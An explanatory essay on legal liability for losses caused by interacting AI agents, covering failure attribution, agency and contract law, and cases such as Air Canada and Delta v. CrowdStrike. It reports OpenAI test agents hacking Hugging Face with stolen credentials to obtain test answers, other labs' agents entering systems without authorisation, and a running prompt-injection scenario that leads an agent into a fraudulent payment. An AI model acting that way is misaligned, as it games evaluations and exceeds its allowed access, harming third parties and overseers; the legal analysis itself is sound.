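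OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI agents give common names to events such as model calls and tool calls, so investigators do not have to translate between three companies' formats. Software can also pass a trace identifier along with a request, and if A, B and C all kept the same identifier, an investigator could put their records in one sequence. But the conventions do not make tampering detectable or require anyone to share records. Companies can also follow the conventions and still leave out the text of the messages, as they often do for privacy reasons, even though investigators need that text most.

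None of these measures would have prevented the attack. They are cheap compared with a lawsuit over $1.5 million, but they only help if all three companies adopt them, and A has the least reason to want them after an attack.

### How well AI can find the cause

Complete logs can run to thousands of entries, so companies will want an AI model to read them. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. In Who&When, the benchmark that introduced the task in 2025, a model reads the log of a failed run by several agents and tries to name the agent and the step responsible. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

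Specialised methods have improved on this. *AgenTracer* presents a small model, trained on deliberately created failures, that beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the step more accurately than the methods it was compared with on both parts of the benchmark, but every method in that comparison was markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Identifying the agent usually identifies a company, which limits how much this weakness matters for liability between companies. It matters more when one company has to show what precaution the other missed.

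Better test data has also shown how misleading some scores can be. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its creators made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the correct answer does not depend on an annotator's opinion. Attribution scores on the benchmark's single-agent runs are close to the maximum, according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which tests only on the multi-agent ones. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can give away the answer, so a high score may not mean a model has checked what went wrong. Canale and Soulis cite a similar problem in earlier benchmarks, where always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

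*ReplayRCA* scores models without labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers then restore the environment to the point where that action applies and let the original agent continue. The model's score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeats its original action. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model proposed a repair that worked, and the differences between models were too small to rank them.

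This is probably the strongest evidence from 2026 that AI can find a point where a different action would have changed the outcome. But in a liability dispute, that point may not be where the fault lies. Requiring an employee's approval would have stopped B's payment, so B could have prevented the loss, but the attack started at A. Canale and Soulis also distinguish an effective repair from the earliest cause.

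The answers also change between runs. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. A company using an AI model to investigate could rerun it until it got an answer the company liked, so the other side should insist on seeing every run.

Models do better when they can run tests as well as read. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge classified the causes of failures on a software engineering benchmark and could run code and inspect errors on an isolated computer. The best version scored 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Not every model benefited from the extra access, and sorting failures into categories is easier than finding the one step in a long chain that caused a failure.

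These results probably overstate how well AI would do in the running case. In most of the experiments, the mistakes were honest and the model had one complete log. Someone investigating a real attack may have three partial logs from companies with opposing interests, and an attacker who tried to hide. The experiments also suggest that better records would not be enough to fix the difficulty of finding the decisive step in a complete log, although Reid and colleagues treat it as a record-keeping problem. For now, AI is useful for suggesting which handoffs to examine first, and investigators should then test its suggestions by replay.

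### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Sometimes no single step may be decisive, because the harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and claim to prove that, above a certain level of AI autonomy, no one can allocate responsibility properly among the individuals involved. If that were true of legal responsibility, much of the effort to divide a loss would be pointless.

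Their model treats responsibility as a set of shares held by individual people and AI agents, and imposes four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only a participant whose action affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** no share can exceed the probability with which that participant could have predicted the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
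- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores is the agent's autonomy, and Λ is the lowest autonomy in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant in the loop can predict some outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of responsibility among *n* participants can then total at most *n*(1 − Λ). They must total 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

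For a loop of three participants, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each participant can have at most a 30% share, so the three shares total at most 90% and the last 10% is assigned to nobody. Better audits would help only if they made the agents less autonomous.

The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, that the feedback settles into a single stable result, and that a participant can predict an outcome to some degree if and only if it can affect that outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, which they say checks only the model's internal consistency. In their example of a densely connected group of trading agents, Λ is 0.621, which is below the threshold.

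The theorem does not apply to the running case because the harm travelled one way, from A's agent to B's and then to C's, and no person took part in a feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that responsibility can always be allocated in one-way chains, however autonomous the agents are.

Other disputes might involve such a loop, but the foreseeability bound conflicts with negligence law. Suppose a driver reads a text message at the wheel and hits a cyclist. If the chance of hitting someone on that trip was one in a thousand, the bound would cap the driver's share at 0.1%. But a court that found injury to be a foreseeable result of driving that way could hold the driver liable for the whole loss. This example involves no AI, so the conflict comes from the bound itself. The bound conflicts even more with strict liability.

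The law does not require completeness either. A victim who cannot prove a claim against anyone bears the loss. Under joint and several liability, the amounts each party can be made to pay add up to more than 100% of the loss, and Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for the shared accountability they think will be necessary. The law can also hold a company liable for what its agent did, but their model does not include companies.

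The proof also seems to have a gap. The limit of 1 − Λ comes from how little each participant knows about the AI agents' private reasoning. But an outcome that happens 90% of the time is easy to predict without knowing that reasoning, so the limit cannot hold for every outcome the theorem covers.

Tibebu and Shemtaga are more convincing when they argue that the effects of individual agents in a feedback loop may not add up to the total effect. An investigator could then run every possible replay and still not find each agent's exact share. But accountability can begin without those shares. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on public administration research that divides accountability into three phases: one party gives an account of its conduct, another questions it, and a judgment follows. A can explain why its delivery-tracking agent was able to send hidden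 instructions to B, and a court can judge that explanation, even if nobody can calculate how much of the $900,000 loss the message caused.

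## Deciding which company answers for an agent's acts

A court can question A about its agent's message only if A is legally responsible for what the agent did. A might object that no employee wrote the message, and B could make the same objection about the payment. These objections are unlikely to succeed, because the law has several ways to treat an agent's acts as a company's own. Those methods work best when one company built the agent, ran it and set its task. They help much less when several companies shared those roles.

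### Why an agent cannot be liable itself

A defendant needs legal personality, which is the capacity to have rights and duties, own property and be sued. People have it, and companies get it by meeting conditions set by legislation, such as registration. No major legal system gives it to software. An agent also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless to the victim.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it. If a robot had its own insurance fund, victims could sue the robot alone, and C would not have to find out who supplied what. But a company could put a small fund behind its robot and keep the rest of its money out of victims' reach. Requiring the company to carry insurance would protect victims just as well without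 that loophole.

### Rules on electronic agents

The oldest rules that tie a program's acts to a company come from electronic commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents did or read the terms. If B's purchasing agent orders photo paper, B cannot escape the order by showing that its staff never saw it.

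In their official comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. A defendant would probably fail if they argued that this reasoning suits a 1999 ordering program better than a language model that plans its own steps. The drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

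Section 14 deals only with forming contracts. Another section of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this by any means, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked. An order that a thief places with a stolen password is not the account holder's act, so an owner whose agent was taken over by an attacker could argue that what the agent did under the attacker's control was not the owner's act.

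The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's actions by whatever procedure the parties to the contract have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take that action, usually the deployer and not the vendor.

Under the Model Law, the other party also cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose B's agent normally buys $3,000 of photo paper a week and suddenly orders $5 million worth. A supplier that should have known B did not expect the order could not hold B to it. This differs from *Quoine*, where the majority looked at what the programmer knew.

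A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one also leaves other law to decide the legal consequences of attributing an action to someone, so it would not determine whether A owes C damages.

### Agency law and responsibility for tools

In the law of agency, a principal authorises another person to act on its behalf and is bound by what that person does within that authority. The principal can also be bound by apparent authority, where its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the person had permission. Under a related rule, vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if the employer was not careless.

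Strictly, none of this covers an AI agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. Courts could still apply the same principles by analogy, and whether they do matters in negligence cases.

C would like a court to treat B's agent as an employee, because C would then only have to show that the agent did something that would have been careless in a human purchasing clerk, such as forwarding strange instructions to a supplier. B would prefer the court to treat the agent as a tool, like a crane. If a crane drops its load, the injured person normally has to prove that the company using it chose, maintained or operated it badly. C would then have to show what B's managers did wrong in setting the agent's permissions or monitoring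 it.

The tool approach seems more likely to prevail, at least at first, because it requires no new legal concept and no decision about what counts as reasonable care by a language model. But some losses will fall on the victim, because an agent can do damage even when the company that runs it was careful.

### The Air Canada and Workday cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

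Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

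The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. The chatbot was on the airline's own website and gave wrong information about the airline's fares, so the tribunal did not need to ask who built the chatbot or whether the builder should share the cost.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the vendor's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the main claims go ahead. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, including rejecting candidates, which would make it their agent under federal discrimination law. She declined to distinguish between decisions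 made by software and by people.

Lin treated Workday the company, not its software, as the agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating. The case does not appear to have reached trial, so it remains unproven that Workday was the employers' agent.

A vendor can therefore face a claim for what its software does in a customer's business, and the customer may be liable too. But Lin was interpreting statutes that expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents, so a court might not take the same approach in an ordinary negligence claim between two businesses.

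### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has legislated against the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section as barring such a defendant from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

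The verbs "develop," "modify" and "use" cover much of the supply chain. A model supplier develops AI, an agent vendor may develop or modify it, and a deployer uses it. If all three are defendants, none of them can argue in its defense that the software acted on its own.

Section 1714.46 does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If a vendor blames the deployer's lax permissions and the deployer blames the vendor's design, the section does not determine which of them pays.

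The autonomy defence would probably have failed in most cases even without the section, because courts already treat software as a tool. The section still helps victims by ruling out the defence before the parties spend money on expert evidence about how independent an agent was.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-known dispute about an agent's acts began in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

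OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It said the AI had used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, and on 26 August it published a technical report alongside an independent one by METR, a research nonprofit. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

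OpenAI has not denied that the agents were its own. The dispute is over whether it broke any law. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face had not acted.

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The group wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly entering computer systems without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group is not asking for damages.

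LASST cites section 1714.46 and argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". This is probably the easiest part of its case, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set the test, and no other company is an obvious candidate.

LASST's right to sue is less secure. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. As its loss, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others on the breach. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that sued the insurer Aetna, ruling that staff time diverted to counter a threat to an organisation's mission can be enough. OpenAI could reply that explaining the news is part of an AI safety group's normal work.

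California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoids this problem because the Unfair Competition Law lets him sue on behalf of the public. His suit, filed in the same court on 16 November, appears to be the first by a US state over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers a whole community. He wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices, and give up any profits from them.

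In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta gives little weight to the agents' independence. He argues that talk of "rogue" AI obscures a foreseeable result of OpenAI's own choices, because the company tested models it knew were dangerous and did so without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. On this theory, the state does not need to show that the agents' acts are legally attributable to OpenAI, because it is suing over what OpenAI's managers did.

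Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even a state attorney general can apparently struggle to get the records, which is discouraging for a company in C's position.

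OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). But similar incidents at other companies are not much of a defence for OpenAI, and they may make the danger look more foreseeable.

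As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling in either suit. Even a ruling against OpenAI would be of limited use in the running case, because OpenAI built, owned and controlled all the attacking agents, and no outsider had compromised them. A court can therefore resolve the whole dispute without choosing between a vendor, a deployer and a counterparty.

### Computer-misuse laws and the problem of intent

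Legislators wrote anti-hacking statutes for human intruders, so a claim under them may fail when an AI agent breaks into a system. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent covers someone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. An agent is not a person who can break either law, and its operator may not have known what the agent was doing.

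LASST tries to meet this requirement through OpenAI's staff. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. LASST points to OpenAI's decision to turn off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests.

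That decision shows that OpenAI accepted the risk that agents might attack someone, but not that it knew they were attacking Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, LASST has evidence of knowledge, but if they missed them, it has evidence only of carelessness, which is not enough under the anti-hacking law.

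LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. The law often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. If courts did the same for agents, this reasoning would be strong evidence against OpenAI. But a court that regards an agent as a tool may find it odd to say it knew anything.

The leading decision on agents under these statutes is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeal over an AI agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for a customer. It takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western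 states, set that order aside on 4 August.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the court's reasoning. The assistant could not "access" Amazon's computers in the statutory sense, because it is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity did not access them either, since the customer's own browser communicated with Amazon, which meant the customer had the access. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent, and the rule of lenity favours the narrower reading of an unclear criminal statute. The court reached the same conclusion under California's anti-hacking law.

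At the hearing, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer that question because it decided that Perplexity did not access the computers.

The ruling is narrow and preliminary. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one who accesses a site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, expects inconsistent results and high defence costs while courts work out how much control is enough. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has returned to the district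 court.

This decision may not help OpenAI much. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked the assistant to shop and had given it access to the account. OpenAI's agents had no outside customer, so if the user of a tool is the one who accesses the computer, that user is OpenAI. LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI did so knowingly.

### When agents choose other agents

Attribution becomes harder when agents find their own partners. B's agent might search a directory for a cheaper printer, pick company D, and send its agent customers' photographs. D's agent might then pass part of the job to another agent. Nobody at B has heard of D or approved it. In agency law, an agent's authority depends on the principal's consent, and it is hard to say what B consented to when it told its agent to find a good price. Srinivasan's complaint that current rules fit badly when several companies'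 agents hand work to one another is strongest in such cases.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, reportedly holds that AI agents are not independent actors. That view leaves no gap in responsibility, because a company answers for whatever its agent does. It fits the 1999 drafters' idea of an agent as a tool, and it is a good answer to a company that says its agent acted alone.

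The disagreement is smaller than it looks because it involves two separate questions. B should answer for its own agent's choice of D, since B gave the agent the power to choose and could have limited it to a list of approved suppliers. Ferguson's principle does not settle whether B also answers for what D's agent does afterwards, because D's agent is not independent of D.

The law already deals with the same situation among people. If B's purchasing manager hires a printing company, that company is normally an independent contractor, so B is not liable for its negligence. But B may be liable for choosing a company that it should have known was unsafe. These rules can apply to AI agents with little change, and they do not require B to have approved every company further down the chain.

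They do require someone to be able to find D. An agent may belong to a person who runs free software at home under a false name. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. If nobody can identify D, the loss will probably fall on the victim or on B, whose agent brought D in. B therefore has a good reason to restrict which other agents its agent can deal with.

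### The agents of A, B and C

In the running case, no agent picked an unknown partner, and each one has an obvious company behind it. The companies will argue over what that makes them responsible for.

| Agent or component | Company behind it | That company's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery-tracking agent | A, which supplies it | An attacker was controlling the agent, so its message was not A's act |
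| Purchasing agent | B, which runs it | A's message deceived the agent |
| Printing and storage agent | C, which runs it | The agent acted on a message from B, a trusted customer |
| Plug-in | P, which published it | A chose to connect the plug-in to its agent |

A has the strongest argument that its agent's act should not count as A's. If a burglar steals an employee's pass and sends a letter on company paper, the company did not write the letter. An attacker who took control of A's agent through a software fault is rather like that burglar. Section 1714.46 might not stop A from making this argument in a California court, because A would be blaming the attacker and not the agent's autonomy. But the argument does not excuse A's own decisions about the plug-in and the agent's messages, so B and C would do better to base their claims on those decisions.

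B's position is different because nobody stole its agent's credentials. The agent acted on a false instruction, using powers that B had given it. If a clerk pays a fake invoice, the company has still made the payment, and B's bank will probably treat the agent's payment the same way. B can blame A for the deception, but it cannot disown the payment or the message its agent sent to C.

C can therefore claim that both A and B contributed to its $600,000 repair bill. B will certainly point out that C's own agent damaged C's systems. If C sues in California, section 1714.46 prevents B from blaming any agent's autonomy but lets B argue that C was careless. That argument fails only because C was not at fault.

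The section may not cover P, since a plug-in can be ordinary software without AI. It would cover the suppliers of the agents' models if anyone sued them, although they are not at fault in the running case.

The anti-hacking statutes give B and C very little recourse. The attacker knowingly broke into A's agent, but nobody has found the attacker, and nobody at A or B meant to enter anyone else's systems.

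## Claims under the contracts between the companies

Because the attacker is missing and P is insolvent, B and C can realistically claim only against A or each other, and the first claims to consider are those under their contracts. A contract claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care or, for some promises, that the defendant was careless. But the same contract may limit the claim to a small part of the loss.

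### Mapping the contracts

It helps to draw a diagram of the companies with a line for each contract. In the running case, A has a contract with B for delivery tracking, and B has one with C for printing and storage, but A and C have no contract with each other. A uses P's plug-in under some kind of licence, the customer presumably bought from B, and each company probably has an agreement with the supplier of its agent's language model.

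Each line can stand for several documents, such as a signed master agreement, yearly order forms and a security policy on the supplier's website. Suppliers change their web pages, so B needs the version that applied on the day of the attack. B should also check which document prevails if two conflict, which country's or state's law governs, and how soon it must notify A of a claim.

The most important terms are warranties, security duties, indemnities, exclusions of indirect loss and the liability cap. There are good examples of several in Delta Air Lines' 2022 agreement with the security company CrowdStrike, which is now the subject of a lawsuit over a faulty software update.

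A warranty is a promise about quality. CrowdStrike (2026) states in its quarterly report to investors that it usually warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and work materially as its online documentation describes. A similar warranty from A might not help B much, because A's agent may have tracked deliveries exactly as documented and still sent a hostile message. *You're Only Liable Twice*, a May 2025 post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, raises the question of whether anyone is in breach when an AI agent works perfectly but produces an unexpected output. Under English law, the answer depends on the wording of the contract or remains open.

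Security duties are more specific. Delta's complaint against CrowdStrike (Delta, 2024) quotes a clause in which CrowdStrike promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to avoid introducing unauthorised back doors, viruses, worms and similar "computer software routines" into Delta's systems. CrowdStrike also promised, without that qualification, not to introduce any later. The second promise is stricter because a supplier breaks it by introducing such a routine, however careful it was, but breaks the first only if its efforts fall short.

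If A had made the same promises to B, the two would argue about the word "software". A prompt injection is ordinary text, which A could say is not a software routine. B would reply that the text did to its agent what a virus does to a computer. Lawyers wrote such clauses with programs in mind, so the argument could go either way.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, most often a loss from a claim by an outsider. CrowdStrike's indemnities generally cover claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property, which would not help B here. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advises that businesses can ask vendors for an indemnity against an agent's unauthorised conduct, and expects vendors to respond by limiting damages and requiring human oversight as a condition of the agreement. An indemnity from A would probably help B more with C's claim than with B's own payment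 to the fraudster, because that payment is not a claim by an outsider. A human oversight condition would seriously weaken B's position, because no employee approved the payment.

Many contracts also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" loss. Roughly, this means loss that arises from the claimant's particular circumstances and would not ordinarily follow from such a breach, but the boundary is unclear. A would argue that the $900,000 is indirect because a message about a parcel doesn't normally lead a customer to pay a stranger. B would argue that the payment resulted directly from the message. An exclusion can be worse for B than a cap because it could reduce B's recovery to nothing. The figures in the running case are based on B winning this point.

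Liability caps are usually based on the price of the service. The table compares the running case with Delta's contract and with a contract between Milhaus and Chatham described in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware.

| Contract | Cap on damages | Excluded losses |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and CrowdStrike | Two times the fees paid during the relevant contract term | Indirect, incidental, punitive and consequential damages |
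| Milhaus and Chatham | Total fees due under the agreement, with three exceptions | Indirect and consequential damages, lost profits and similar losses |
| A and B | One year's fees, $200,000 | None assumed |

A liability cap based on price has little connection to how much damage an agent can cause. A's fees reflect the value of tracking information, but its agent sends messages to another agent that can make large payments.

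### Whether the agents' messages form a contract

If the signed agreement has no useful security term, B might look for one in what the agents exchanged. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, agents can form contracts without human review. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 article by the law firm Venable, adds that a platform's terms may bind a company even though no person clicked to accept them. Courts have enforced agreements formed through automated conduct where one side reasonably communicated its terms and the other side's conduct indicated acceptance.

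An exchange about whether a parcel has arrived contains no promise about security. A's agent card gives B's agent instructions for authenticating, but no assurance that later messages will be harmless. B would have a better argument if the card linked to terms of use that included a security promise and B's agent read them before continuing. Even then, A could point to the signed contract, which may well have a clause making it the entire agreement between the companies.

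This argument is risky for B, because if its agent can accept A's security promises by using the service, it can also accept a disclaimer or a lower liability cap that nobody at B has read.

Using the same protocol doesn't create a contract between the companies either. Google published A2A under the Apache License 2.0, and Anthropic first published MCP under the MIT License. Both are standard open-source licences that supply the software "as is", without warranties, and disclaim the developers' liability for damage from using it. The Apache licence makes an exception where the law requires one, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. B would therefore struggle to recover from A2A's developers on the ground that the protocol lets agents send each other free text.

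These disclaimers protect the people who wrote the protocol software, but not A against claims by B. A's promises to B are in a separate contract, and the Apache licence expressly lets a company offer its own warranty at its own risk. But if P released its plug-in under a similar licence, A would have had little claim against P even if P were solvent.

### When a liability cap fails

Courts usually enforce caps on liability in contracts between businesses. A cap may not apply if the contract makes an exception or the law bars enforcement.

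Contracts often remove the liability cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breach of confidentiality and data breaches, although some set a second, higher cap for data breaches instead. An exception for data breaches probably wouldn't help B recover the $900,000, because the fraudster took money, not personal data. The corrupted photographs are closer to a data breach, but C was storing them, so B would need a clause wide enough to cover data that A never held.

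If a contract's liability cap has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the governing law determines whether the cap applies to them. Gross negligence is carelessness much worse than an ordinary mistake, and wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing, but US states define the terms differently. New York courts won't enforce a cap against a claim for gross negligence, though they reserve that term for conduct close to intentional wrongdoing. Under California's Civil Code, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In 2025, the state's Supreme Court ruled that this prohibits caps on liability for wilful injury as well as complete exclusions, but that businesses can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

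English law has no general rule that gross negligence removes a cap on liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability through its own standard terms, or limits its liability for negligence, generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. If the cap is a sum of money, the court considers what resources the business had to meet the liability and whether it could have bought insurance. A cap negotiated by two well-advised companies will usually be considered reasonable. These controls do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, so two foreign companies that pick English law for convenience may lose them without realizing it.

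In the EU, national law mostly determines whether a contract can limit liability. A German company cannot exclude liability for its own intentional acts in advance, and German courts generally strike down standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. French law does not apply a liability cap when the fault is intentional or gross, and it disregards any clause that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, adds a narrower rule. A company that imposes terms about data access and use on another business cannot use those terms to limit its liability for intentional acts or gross negligence.

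B's chances of defeating A's cap therefore depend partly on a governing-law clause that B probably gave little attention when it signed up for delivery tracking.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

*Delta v. CrowdStrike* is a useful comparison, although it involves no AI agent, because a supplier's software damaged a customer's systems and the loss was many times the cap. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software that disabled more than eight million Windows devices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta alleges that the update added a 21st data field to the 20 defined in the certified software. Falcon then tried to read memory it had no permission to access, and Windows crashed. Administrators could not fix the machines remotely, so staff repaired them one at a time. Delta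 cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and puts its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million.

Delta accuses CrowdStrike of skipping basic precautions. It says a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault, and that CrowdStrike sent the update out widely at once instead of starting with a small group of customers. Delta had also left automatic updates switched off, and says CrowdStrike sent this one anyway. The complaint quotes CrowdStrike's analysis from August 2024, in which the company accepted that such updates "should have staged deployment".

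CrowdStrike replied that Delta was responsible for its own slow recovery. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, asked why other airlines had recovered much faster and put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike also denied gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and lawyers told TechTarget that this denial suggested what arguments a court would hear.

The companies sued each other on 25 October 2024, Delta in a Georgia state court and CrowdStrike in a federal one. CrowdStrike wanted to hold Delta to the contract's cap of twice the fees paid, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also relied on the exclusion of indirect and consequential damages, according to the law firm FMG Law. If Carlinsky's estimate is right, Delta would recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

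In December, CrowdStrike asked the state court to dismiss Delta's case. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to turn a breach of contract into tort claims, which are claims for civil wrongs, such as negligence, that do not depend on a contract. CrowdStrike said Georgia's economic loss rule prevented this.

CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe's decision of 16 May 2025. She let Delta's gross negligence claim continue, noting that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". She also allowed the computer trespass claim, because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates and had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly entered its systems without authorisation. She rejected Delta's claim that CrowdStrike used false statements to get it to sign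 the June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim and a claim under Georgia's consumer protection statute.

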